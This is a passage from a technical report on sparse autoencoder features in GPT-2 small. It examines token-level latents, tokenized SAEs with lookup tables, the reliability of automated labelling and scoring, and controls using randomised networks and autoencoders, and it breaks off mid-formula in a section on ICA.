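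Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of five layer 8 dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. They scored complexity from 1 (a unigram) to 5 (deep semantics), and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions).

| Dictionary | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
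| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

With a lookup table, complexity scores were 1.8 points higher in the ReLU dictionary and 1.3 higher in the TopK one, while consistency scores showed no clear pattern. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the sample is too small to be definitive. Scores also vary widely among dictionaries without a lookup table. Bloom's ReLU dictionary scores 1.4 points higher for complexity than Dooms and Wilhelm's ReLU dictionary without a table, and only half a point below their best tokenized one. Bloom used twice as many latents and different training text, and either could matter. A training error also left the lookup table in Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized ReLU dictionary at its starting values.

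The latents that replace the token latents mostly represent short patterns or parts of words, rather than topics. Dooms and Wilhelm sorted roughly the first 25 latents of the tokenized TopK dictionary. About half were bigrams or other short patterns, such as "shown that" and a number followed by "feet" or "meters". Four represented parts of words, and only one, for movie storylines, had an overall theme. Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation predicts this, since common bigrams are the next most valuable thing to memorise once the table handles single tokens. They suggest extending the table to longer n-grams.

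The experiment shows that the training setup determines whether the latents contain token information, but not that training creates this information. The table has 50,257 entries, each used for exactly one token, so counting these entries along with the 12,288 latents makes 80% of the dictionary token features. In the forum discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, one of the researchers reports that the trained entries also work well as detectors. For prompts of 128 tokens, the entry closest to the final stream vector was the one for the last token in 88% of cases at layer 10 and 98% at layer 5. GPT-2 small evidently encodes the current token strongly in the stream, and a faithful dictionary has to represent it somewhere.

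At layer 0, a lookup table could store each token embedding exactly, so the latents would only have to represent position. At layer 1, it could store the combined effect of the embedding and the first block on each token, and the remaining latents would show what context adds. The published tokenized dictionaries start at layer 5, so nobody seems to have tried this at layers 0 and 1.

### The objection about 50,000 extra entries

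A commenter on the forum post asked whether the lookup table helps only because it makes the dictionary larger. The table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000 latents, and any autoencoder would probably improve with that many more vectors. A fair comparison would use an ordinary dictionary of the same total size.

The researchers replied that they had tried ordinary dictionaries with up to 49,152 latents, 64 times the width of the stream. A tokenized dictionary with 6,144 latents still reconstructed the stream better. The tokenized dictionary has 56,401 vectors if its table is included, so the totals are similar. The researchers added that they use the table only for reconstruction and do not count its entries as features. The commenter agreed that an entry differs from a latent, since it always contributes the same vector while a latent can vary in strength, but pointed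 out that the table still affects the loss.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their comparison. They trained for only 130 million tokens, and near the end the large ordinary dictionary was improving slightly faster. A bug had left the table at its starting values in most of the tokenized dictionaries in this experiment, although that would make the tokenized results worse rather than better. The commenter proposed a stricter test, with about 56,000 vectors on each side, 300 million training tokens, and one fewer active latent for the tokenized dictionary to offset the table entry. The researchers called this completely fair and said they would look into it, but the discussion contains no result.

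Another suggestion was to subtract the token's entry before the encoder, because otherwise the encoder receives the whole vector but has to rebuild only part of it. The researchers had trained some dictionaries with the token directions removed from the encoder's input. In those, a latent for "Golden Gate Bridge" tended not to fire directly on "Golden", "Gate" or "Bridge", which made it harder to interpret. Even a latent for a longer phrase seems to rely partly on the identity of the current token.

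### Larger dictionaries have more specific latents

The number of latents in a dictionary also affects how many of them represent single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm examined layer 8 dictionaries of different sizes. The small ones have too few latents to represent individual tokens or small groups of them. Medium-sized ones have many latents that each cover several tokens, and in the largest, latents increasingly fire on specific tokens.

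Statistics in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) for a series of layer 8 dictionaries show why this happens. As the dictionary grows from 768 latents to 98,304, the squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14, but the number of active latents per token stays between about 35 and 44. More latents share roughly the same number of activations, so an average latent fires on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the largest. A latent that fires so rarely has to represent something specific. A particular word is an obvious candidate, though a narrow topic would also fit.

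Cho and colleagues found a similar trend with their strict definition. The published percentage rises from 0.8% in dictionaries four times as wide as the stream to 1.48% in those 32 times as wide, roughly in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.3. The number of latents that meet the definition rises from about 25 to 364, nearly fifteenfold for an eightfold increase in width. Cho and colleagues do not say which layers the smaller dictionaries cover, which matters because 91% of the 364 come from layer 0.

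By another measure, the share of token features falls as dictionaries grow. According to the discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, about 25% of latents in the largest ordinary dictionary have directions similar to a token's table entry, compared with up to 66% in smaller ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results. If the 66% is for the smallest dictionary, which has 3,072 latents, the number of token-like latents still grows from about 2,000 to about 12,000 in the largest. Larger dictionaries also have more dead latents, which lowers the percentage.

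These results mean that the percentage of token features in Bloom's early-layer dictionaries should not be treated as a property of GPT-2 small, because OpenAI's larger dictionaries could give a different percentage for the same residual stream.

### Whether other training methods find fewer token features

Large differences between published autoencoders may not be due to the training method. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version of Cho and colleagues' paper, reports that single-token features are about 46 times as common at layer 0 in Google's dictionaries for Gemma as in LlamaScope, a set for Llama models. But the two sets describe different models with different vocabularies. In the later version, Cho and colleagues also explain that their activation tests find almost no single-token features in LlamaScope because a conversion step altered its activations.

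They therefore used a second method, which ignores activations and looks for latents whose decoder direction is close to one token embedding and much less close to any other. They found 280 of them in LlamaScope at layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the ratio of 46 depends heavily on the counting method.

However, the second method can't measure how common token features are. It accepts a latent only if the gap between its two closest embeddings is in the top 1% for its layer, so it can never select more than 1% of a dictionary. Cho and colleagues applied it to eight kinds of autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the latents in six of them, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference there. But these values are just below the method's 1% maximum, so the dictionaries could contain very different numbers of token features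 and still produce almost the same result.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the training objective and keep the model fixed. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary autoencoders find so many token-specific features because they treat every token as an independent example. Meaning usually stays similar from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change quickly. Their autoencoder reserves 20% of its latents for the slowly changing part. An extra loss term pushes these latents towards similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations on unrelated texts.

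Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoder on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The activations of the reserved 20% of latents grouped exam questions by subject, while those of the other 80% mostly grouped tokens by part of speech. An ordinary dictionary with a similar structure also grouped tokens mainly by part of speech. The residual stream therefore contained information about the subject that training with the usual objective had largely failed to capture. This supports the view that training favours token features in the middle of a model, but it does not show that the same information exists in the first few layers of GPT-2 small.

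In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of single tokens. Their simplest version averages the stream vectors over a passage and reconstructs the average. At layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, 34.8% of a random sample of 1,000 latents represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary dictionary trained on the same text. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples from different documents shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. Latents without a clear pattern also fail this test, so the remaining latents are not all token features.

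Averaging activations over a passage changes the autoencoder's input as well as its objective. In a passage of 32 tokens, a component present on only one token shrinks to 1/32 of its strength, while a topic present throughout keeps its full strength. A latent reduces reconstruction error in proportion to the square of the component's strength, so token latents become much less useful. The autoencoder then describes passages rather than the vectors that GPT-2 small's layers receive at each position.

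Averaging embeddings over a passage could even make layer 0 appear to have high-level features. The average for a passage about a trial would combine the embeddings of "judge", "court" and "jury", and an autoencoder trained on many such averages could learn a latent for legal topics. The words in the passage would be enough to produce this latent, even though no attention layer or MLP had run.

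## Are token-level features simply easier to label?

Bloom's dictionaries contain too many latents for people to read one by one, so researchers use automated interpretability. A language model writes a short label for each latent, such as "the word 'panic'", and a second model tries to predict from the label where the latent fires. Token features are easier to label because all their examples contain the same active word, which the first model only has to copy. A high score on the second model's predictions may therefore reflect only how easy the task was.

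### How labels are written and scored

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active, with the activation at each token, and had it write a label. Neuronpedia seems to use the same format for Bloom's dictionaries, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini writing the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead showed Llama 3.1 70B forty whole passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with the active tokens marked.

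There are three common ways to score a label. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on every token of some passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model picks out the passages that should activate the latent. In fuzzing, every passage activates the latent and has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

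The research group EleutherAI tested detection and fuzzing on GPT-2 in 2024, mainly because they cost far less than simulation. For detection, it used 50 passages that activate the latent, from weakly to strongly, and 20 random ones that don't. For fuzzing, it used 50 correctly marked passages and 20 with the marks on other tokens. The score is the balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct answers on the 50}}{50} + \frac{\text{correct answers on the 20}}{20}\right).$$

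Guessing gives about 0.5.

Suppose one latent fires on every "stop". Another, an example from EleutherAI, fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A third fires on four of the 32 tokens in any passage about a court case, with no obvious rule for which four. The table shows how a plausible label for each would score if the scoring model followed it exactly. The simulation column assumes ten passages, five of which activate the latent, and activations that are either on or off.

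| Latent fires on | Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every "stop" | the word "stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | the word "stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| four tokens in each court passage | court cases | 0.26 | 1 | 0.5 |

The label "the word 'stop'" scores perfectly for both "stop" latents, although one of them activates only in passages containing "don't stop" or "won't stop". Those passages all contain "stop" and random passages rarely do, so the test doesn't contradict the label. In fuzzing, the incorrectly marked words are words other than "stop", which the label also rules out. The label "court cases" describes the subject correctly but scores badly on two of the three tests because it doesn't identify the active tokens.

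The simulation scores follow from a formula. If the latent fires on a share $p$ of the tokens, and the label predicts a share $q$ that includes all of them, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}.$$

For the court latent, $p$ is 20/320 and $q$ is 160/320, which gives 0.26. The formula also shows how much the choice of passages raises the score of the incomplete "stop" label. If only one "stop" in 20 follows "don't" or "won't" in ordinary text, the correlation there is about $\sqrt{1/20}$, or 0.22. The detection score would fall to 0.5 if all 20 non-activating passages contained "stop" in other contexts.

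*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness in tests that use the usual mixture of strongest and random examples. A sparse latent is inactive on most random text, so the test mainly measures whether a model can distinguish large activations from zero.

Detection is better at revealing context missing from a label when the word is very common. In one dictionary for a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, about 81% of random 32-token passages contain it. A scorer using the label "the" would wrongly accept those passages, so the label would score only about 0.6 on detection, but it could still score 1 on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues describe the same pattern and recommend using both tests. But for a rarer word such as "stop", neither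 test would reveal the missing context.

### Scores by layer and by type of feature

Nobody seems to have published automated scores for each layer of GPT-2 small, or separate scores for its token and context features. The closest evidence by layer is Kissane and colleagues' manual check of attention outputs, in which the first five layers had a larger share of interpretable latents than the other seven. It did not separate token features from the rest.

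In the larger models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers and roughly constant scores after the first few. Their examples suggest this may be because many early latents group tokens with no shared meaning. A short description would fit such latents badly, even where a list of the tokens would fit well. One latent from the earliest layer has a label that begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", and scores 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. Another from the same layer, for adjectives such as "skilled" and "qualified", scores 0.88 and 0.83. A few examples can't establish this explanation, and the early layers of GPT-2 small may differ.

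Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B depend on the procedure by varying the source of the texts, the random choice of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. For Pythia, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Averages were more stable, with mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 on four collections of text. A single latent's score is therefore not very informative, but an average for each layer could be if one team used the same procedure throughout.

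Detection was the most stable test and fuzzing the least. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when van der Ben and colleagues only paraphrased the labels. Yet Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection). EleutherAI's experience with GPT-2 is another reason for caution about fuzzing, since the scoring model largely failed to identify when the wrong tokens were marked.

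Cho and colleagues compare types of feature in GPT-2 small and find that the Neuronpedia label contains the top activating token for 64% of their single-token latents and 8% of the rest. This shows that labels for single-token latents usually name the token, but not that they are more accurate, because the measure only checks whether the label contains a particular string. The impossible layer 0 label that describes "single" followed by a number would pass this check, while the correct label "number words" would fail it for a latent that fires on "two", "three" and "nine".

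We would also expect the 8% if the labels were good, because a latent for court cases should have a label about court cases, whichever word activates it most. The remaining latents are also not specifically context features, since they presumably include the thousands that failed only the complete-word rule.

A correct label can require little understanding. Cho and colleagues also found that for 89% of the single-token latents, the output token that the decoder direction most promotes is also the token that activates the latent most strongly, compared with 12% of the other latents. A program could print the most promoted token as the label without reading any examples, and by the string measure it would do better than the language models that wrote Neuronpedia's labels.

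### Wrong labels where only the token and position matter

Even at layer 0, some latents have conflicting automatic labels. The table shows three of these latents, with the output tokens that each latent's direction most promotes.

| Latent | GPT-3.5's label | GPT-4o-mini's label | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6412 | words related to positions or statements being taken | indicators of positive actions or outcomes | pos (4.31), position (2.05), POS (2.03), posing (1.91) |
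| 15294 | numbers written in a special character format | highly repeated or significant symbols and characters within a text | ½ (4.63), ¾ (2.13), ¼ (2.04), » (1.84) |
| 11715 | phrases related to strategic positioning or planning | instances of the word "positioning" and its variations | positioning (3.19), positioned (2.93), Position (2.01) |

On Neuronpedia's page for latent 6412, "pos" scores more than twice as high as any other token. The other entries have similar spellings but not always similar meanings. One is "posal", the end of "proposal". The right label is therefore probably "the token 'pos' without a leading space". "Positive" is not among the top ten, so GPT-4o-mini may have treated "pos" as an abbreviation. GPT-3.5's label is closer, but it describes the meaning of words that contain the fragment.

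Latent 15294 is harder to label, because the "½" in Neuronpedia's list is probably not a fraction. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, and it can split a rare character into several tokens. Many bytes aren't printable, so the vocabulary writes each byte as a stand-in symbol, and the symbol for byte 189 is "½". All ten of the latent's top tokens, including "»" and "¿", are stand-ins for bytes between 178 and 191, which would be unlikely if the latent were about numbers. The fraction takes two bytes, which the vocabulary would write as "Â½". The right label is probably "byte 189 as a separate token". GPT-3.5 seems to have read the symbols literally, and GPT-4o-mini's label is too vague to be useful.

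Neuronpedia's list for latent 11715 supports GPT-4o-mini's label, while GPT-3.5's label describes a theme instead of a word. But GPT-4o-mini, the newer model, was wrong about latent 6412, so one model being better does not fully explain the disagreements.

These corrected labels are inferences from the decoder directions. Running the encoder on all 50,257 tokens would test them and show whether latent 6412, for example, also fires weakly on "POS". Three pages are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that token features aren't always easy for a language model to label. Whole words are easy, but a fragment or a byte has no meaning of its own, and the model may invent one.

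Such mistakes can make a layer seem more sophisticated than it is. Someone who read only the label "strategic positioning or planning" could conclude that GPT-2 small represents strategy before its first block has run. The same concern applies to much more ambitious labels, such as "reasoning". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose to test features given this label by inserting suspected cue words into other text and searching for counterexamples.

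### Precision, coverage and complexity

Let $L$ mean that the label applies to a token in its context, and $F$ that the latent fires there. Precision and coverage are then

$$\text{precision} = P(F \mid L), \qquad \text{coverage} = P(L \mid F).$$

For the latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" has perfect coverage but low precision. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but misses "won't stop". Neither coverage nor precision measures how complex a concept is, so a label can score high whether it describes one token or an idea that takes a paragraph to explain.

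Low precision seems to be common. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They test labels on sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. Such sentences would expose the incomplete "stop" label. EleutherAI tested 300 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary by having a model read each label and write ten sentences that should activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the ten sentences activated the latent, either because the label left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples.

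A latent can also fail to fire on texts that fit its label perfectly. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They call the share of these new texts that activate the latent its sensitivity. This corresponds to the precision of a label that describes the examples exactly.

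In a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts written to resemble ones that activate them, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity (the share of new texts on which a latent fires) and the automated score was only 0.24. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so poor imitations do not explain the failures.

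Tian and colleagues excluded latents that often stopped firing when they shortened the texts, and warn that this may favour simpler features. They did not report results for the first layers of GPT-2 small. Token features in those layers should score well on sensitivity, since a layer 0 latent for "pos" fires every time the token appears within the first 128 positions. But a model that imitates the examples could easily write "pos" with a space before it, which is a different token. The latent would then seem insensitive because the model had no access to the token boundaries.

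Coverage mostly depends on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples are concise and specific, but become less accurate as activations weaken. EleutherAI found the same with GPT-2, where labels based on examples of every strength scored higher. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues also found that strong activations fit a latent's interpretation better than weak ones. They suggest that a latent's direction may lie at a slight angle to the real feature's direction, which would make it respond weakly to other things. A label based on strong examples can therefore fit those examples but be wrong about most of the tokens on which the latent fires.

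Some researchers now rate complexity separately. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o classifies each latent as low-level, high-level or undiscernible and also gives it an interpretability score from 1 to 5. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o name the type of trigger as well as give a score. Wang and colleagues keep their count of high-level features out of their interpretability score altogether. Their score combines $r^+$, the share of four active passages that the label matches, with $r^-$, the share of four inactive passages that it correctly rejects:

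$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

A label that matches every passage scores zero, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A label that matches all four active passages but excludes only two inactive ones scores 0.67. The formula penalises vague labels, but an accurate label for a single token can still score as high as an accurate label for an abstract concept. Dooms and Wilhelm's blind ratings are the nearest equivalent for GPT-2 small, but cover only layer 8.

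### An easy label may still be correct

Being easy to write doesn't make a label less likely to be correct. If latent 6412 fires on "pos" and nothing else, then "the token 'pos'" is a complete description of when it fires, and a more sophisticated label would be worse. After layer 0, however, the scores can't reliably distinguish a latent like this from one like the "stop" latent, which has a hidden condition.

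To test for true token features, EleutherAI selected latents with no more than 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent still fired without its usual context.

EleutherAI ran this test on 1,000 latents from every second layer of GPT-2 and found that a substantial portion of those in the earlier layers don't depend on context. These latents are easy to label because a label that names the tokens is largely true. A similar search for latents that fire only after a small set of preceding tokens found just a handful. The test counts any activation above zero, so context could still change how strongly a latent fires.

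Even a perfect label for a token-level feature describes only when the feature fires, which depends on the text as well as on what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features even after randomly shuffling their model's weights.

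## Would an untrained network give equally interpretable features?

The single-token features that Bricken and colleagues found in a model with shuffled weights suggest a control experiment in which a researcher replaces a language model's trained weights with random numbers, trains autoencoders on the resulting activations, and scores the latents in the usual way. The random network has learned nothing, so its latents cannot represent learned computation. If they score as well as latents from the trained network, a high score cannot show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The two dictionaries could still contain different features even if their scores were equal.

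### Trained and random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Random blocks | trained | random |
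| Random throughout | random | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Noise control | new random vector at every position | trained |

The entries of a randomised weight matrix come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained entries. This keeps the weights at their trained scale, unlike in the step 0 version. In the noise control, a word has a different vector each time it appears, so the network cannot consistently identify it.

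Their TopK autoencoders had 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens of web text and sampled 100 of its latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether a label identifies the active tokens. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

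For Pythia-6.9b, the results for the trained and random versions overlap, while the noise control is near 0.5. Pythia-160m is the closest model to GPT-2 small, with the same number of blocks and the same residual stream width. Heap and colleagues plot its results as curves without giving average scores. They describe the trained and random versions as similar, with lower scores in later layers than in early ones.

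The noise control has trained blocks but no consistent token vectors, and its labels do no better than chance. Many labels score well in the fully random version, which has consistent token vectors but no trained weights. A high fuzzing score therefore seems to depend more on each token having a stable vector than on the network having learned anything.

The scores also depend only weakly on the quality of the dictionary. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues tried an autoencoder with only twice as many latents as residual stream dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its interpretability scores were similar. Another set of autoencoders for the same model, trained on one million tokens instead of a billion, scored only slightly lower in the earliest layers, although the gap grew sharply in later ones. A good score for an early layer may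 therefore be weak evidence about the model or the autoencoder.

Variance explained was also similar in the trained and random networks. The increase in loss from reconstruction cannot be used to compare them, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an autoencoder.

### How closely latents are tied to single tokens

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features than the random ones, even where the scores were similar. To test this, they took the examples that activated each latent most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more of them. This measure is similar to the logarithm of Gao and colleagues' effective number of tokens.

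Entropy rises with depth in the trained models. It is generally lower in the random models and does not rise in this way, so their latents remain tied to one token or a few. The noise control has high entropy at every layer because its latents show no pattern in which tokens they fire on.

Heap and colleagues also publish the scores and entropies of two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9b. The table gives averages for the four latents from layers 0 and 4 and for the twelve from layers 8 to 28, in the paper's numbering. It omits the step 0 version, whose two latents at layer 0 scored 0.82 and 0.84.

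| Version | Score, layers 0 and 4 | Score, layers 8 to 28 | Entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Entropy, layers 8 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Random blocks | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random throughout | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The trained model's advantage in the early layers could be chance, since each average covers only four latents and the scores of the random networks' latents range from 0.57 to 0.98. The difference in entropy in the later layers is clearer, but in layers 0 and 4 the trained model's latents are about as closely tied to single tokens as those of the random networks.

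The noise control shows that a feature can have high entropy without being abstract. Latents that fire on many different tokens and still have accurate labels are better evidence of abstraction. Heap and colleagues find such latents only in the trained models. One, at layer 20, fires on parts of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. In the random networks, labels tend to become less accurate as entropy rises.

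A latent can also have low entropy and still depend on context. One that fires on "stop" only after "don't" would have zero entropy, just like one that fires on every "stop". This measure could therefore be the same for a trained network with many bigram features in its early layers and a random network with none.

Some of the random networks' latents group unrelated words. One at layer 4 of the fully random network fires on "audio" and "laid". Its label describes technical audio and media terms but also names both words, and it scores 0.98. A person would probably not call "audio and laid" a concept, but the scoring model only has to recognise the two words.

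### How token identity survives random weights

A random network preserves the identity of its input tokens. Whatever the weights are, the residual stream after the first block of GPT-2 small includes the token embedding, and the MLP's output depends partly on it. Random weights can change the vector for "panic", but in much the same way each time the word appears.

Heap and colleagues give a simpler mathematical version of this argument. Suppose that an input is a combination of a few feature directions, with some noise:

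$$x = Dz + \epsilon.$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $z$ is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon.$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the strengths $z$ the same. An autoencoder trained on $Wx$ could therefore find a latent for each feature, as long as $W$ has not pushed the directions too close together. For token embeddings, $z$ could just record which token is present.

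A real block also has nonlinearities, so Heap and colleagues tested a random two-layer MLP on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. They found that autoencoders could describe the MLP's outputs with relatively few active latents even when the inputs were random noise. Random networks may therefore preserve structure already in their inputs and also make those inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know which effect explains the Pythia results.

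They also acknowledge that carrying token identity forward is a basic form of computation. An autoencoder that finds token features in a random network may be describing that network correctly. The control does not show that such features are false or that autoencoders trained on real models find nothing more.

### What the control can show at layer 0

A dictionary that takes only the embeddings as input gets the same input from the trained network and from a control that keeps the trained embeddings. For example, Neuronpedia lists a latent for the word "Independent" in Bloom's layer 0 dictionary. Replacing every block of GPT-2 small with random weights would leave this latent unchanged. Equal interpretability scores would therefore be guaranteed, and would not be evidence about how the trained blocks work.

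Randomising the embeddings as well makes the comparison more useful. Each token would still have its own fixed vector, but "single" with and without a leading space would no longer have similar vectors. Latents that have to cover several tokens would combine unrelated tokens, so their labels might score worse than those for the trained embeddings. That difference would show that training has organised the vocabulary, but not that any layer has computed something from it.

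With random position embeddings, neighbouring positions would be no more alike than distant ones, so a dictionary would gain little by grouping neighbours. A latent for position 41 could still have a perfectly accurate label. Interpretability scores would therefore not reflect the absence of the smooth curve that trained position embeddings form, even though the curve is an obvious effect of training.

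From layer 1 onwards, the trained and random networks produce different residual stream vectors from the same text. The control can therefore test whether GPT-2 small's trained blocks add features that random blocks don't.

### Larger differences in small models

Heap and colleagues report that a 2023 experiment by Bricken and colleagues gave a different result, in which automated scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues see something similar in their smallest models. Random versions of Pythia-70m score relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrows as the models grow.

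This makes the Pythia-6.9b result harder to apply to GPT-2 small, which is much closer in size to the models with larger gaps. Heap and colleagues still describe the trained and random versions of Pythia-160m as similar, so the two may differ only in degree.

Part of the disagreement could come from training the autoencoders on different activations. Bricken and colleagues used the activations of 512 MLP neurons, whereas Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries the token embedding forward directly. A random MLP transforms the embedding before its neurons represent the token, which may make the features harder to label. But this cannot explain the gap in Pythia-70m, where the autoencoders were also trained on the residual stream.

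Heap and colleagues suggest that the number of latents matters. They used 64 latents per residual stream dimension, so larger models had larger dictionaries. Pythia-70m had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Pythia-6.9b had 262,144, about five per token, which makes it much easier for latents to specialise in single tokens.

However, dictionary size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Heap and colleagues varied it from 12,288 to 98,304 latents for Pythia-160m, the scores stayed fairly stable and the versions ranked in the same order. That range includes the 24,576 latents of Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

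The kind of data may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), cited by Heap and colleagues, found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In language, a rare word often has a specific meaning, so even a random network receives sparse, meaningful inputs. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on how several pieces are arranged. An autoencoder is unlikely to find it unless the network has already combined their positions.

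### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A different control keeps the language model trained but limits what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions. One fixes the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another fixes the encoder's. The third lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

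The tests of these autoencoders covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. At layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents per token, ordinary autoencoders of one type had an average interpretability score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the version with partly fixed decoder directions. In another type of autoencoder, partly fixing the directions reduced the variance explained from 0.85 to 0.79.

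The third version is less restricted than the name "random baseline" suggests. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. That is large compared with the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream, so the decoder can still learn a great deal. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, is also free to learn.

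Fixing the encoder completely had a larger effect. Only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, and the variance explained fell to 0.60. That is still a substantial share for directions chosen at random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that standard scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned a meaningful set of features, but they present this as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

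A fixed random encoder could produce unusually interpretable latents at layer 0 of GPT-2 small. For any latent's encoder direction, some token has the largest dot product with it. If training sets the threshold just below that value, the latent fires on that token and almost nothing else, and its label can name the token. An autoencoder built from such latents might reconstruct the embeddings poorly, but many of its latents would be easy to interpret.

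Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Each type explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%, and all four mostly found the most common features. This supports Dooms and Wilhelm's view that the frequencies of tokens and short sequences in the training text shape what a dictionary contains. The experiment does not directly test Bloom's dictionaries, because it did not include the older ReLU design he used.

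### Interpretable directions without an autoencoder

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, compared methods on the early layers of GPT-2 small. They used independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that finds directions along which the data's distribution is as far from normal as possible. ICA gives at most one component per dimension, so it can find no more than 768 in GPT-2 small's stream. According to *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the released components describe the stream after each block, so their "layer 0" is layer 1 in this report.

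To compare directions, Liu and Han used excess kurtosis, a measure of how often a quantity takes extreme values. If $z$ is the stream vector's dot product with a direction and $\bar z$ is its mean, the excess kurtosis is

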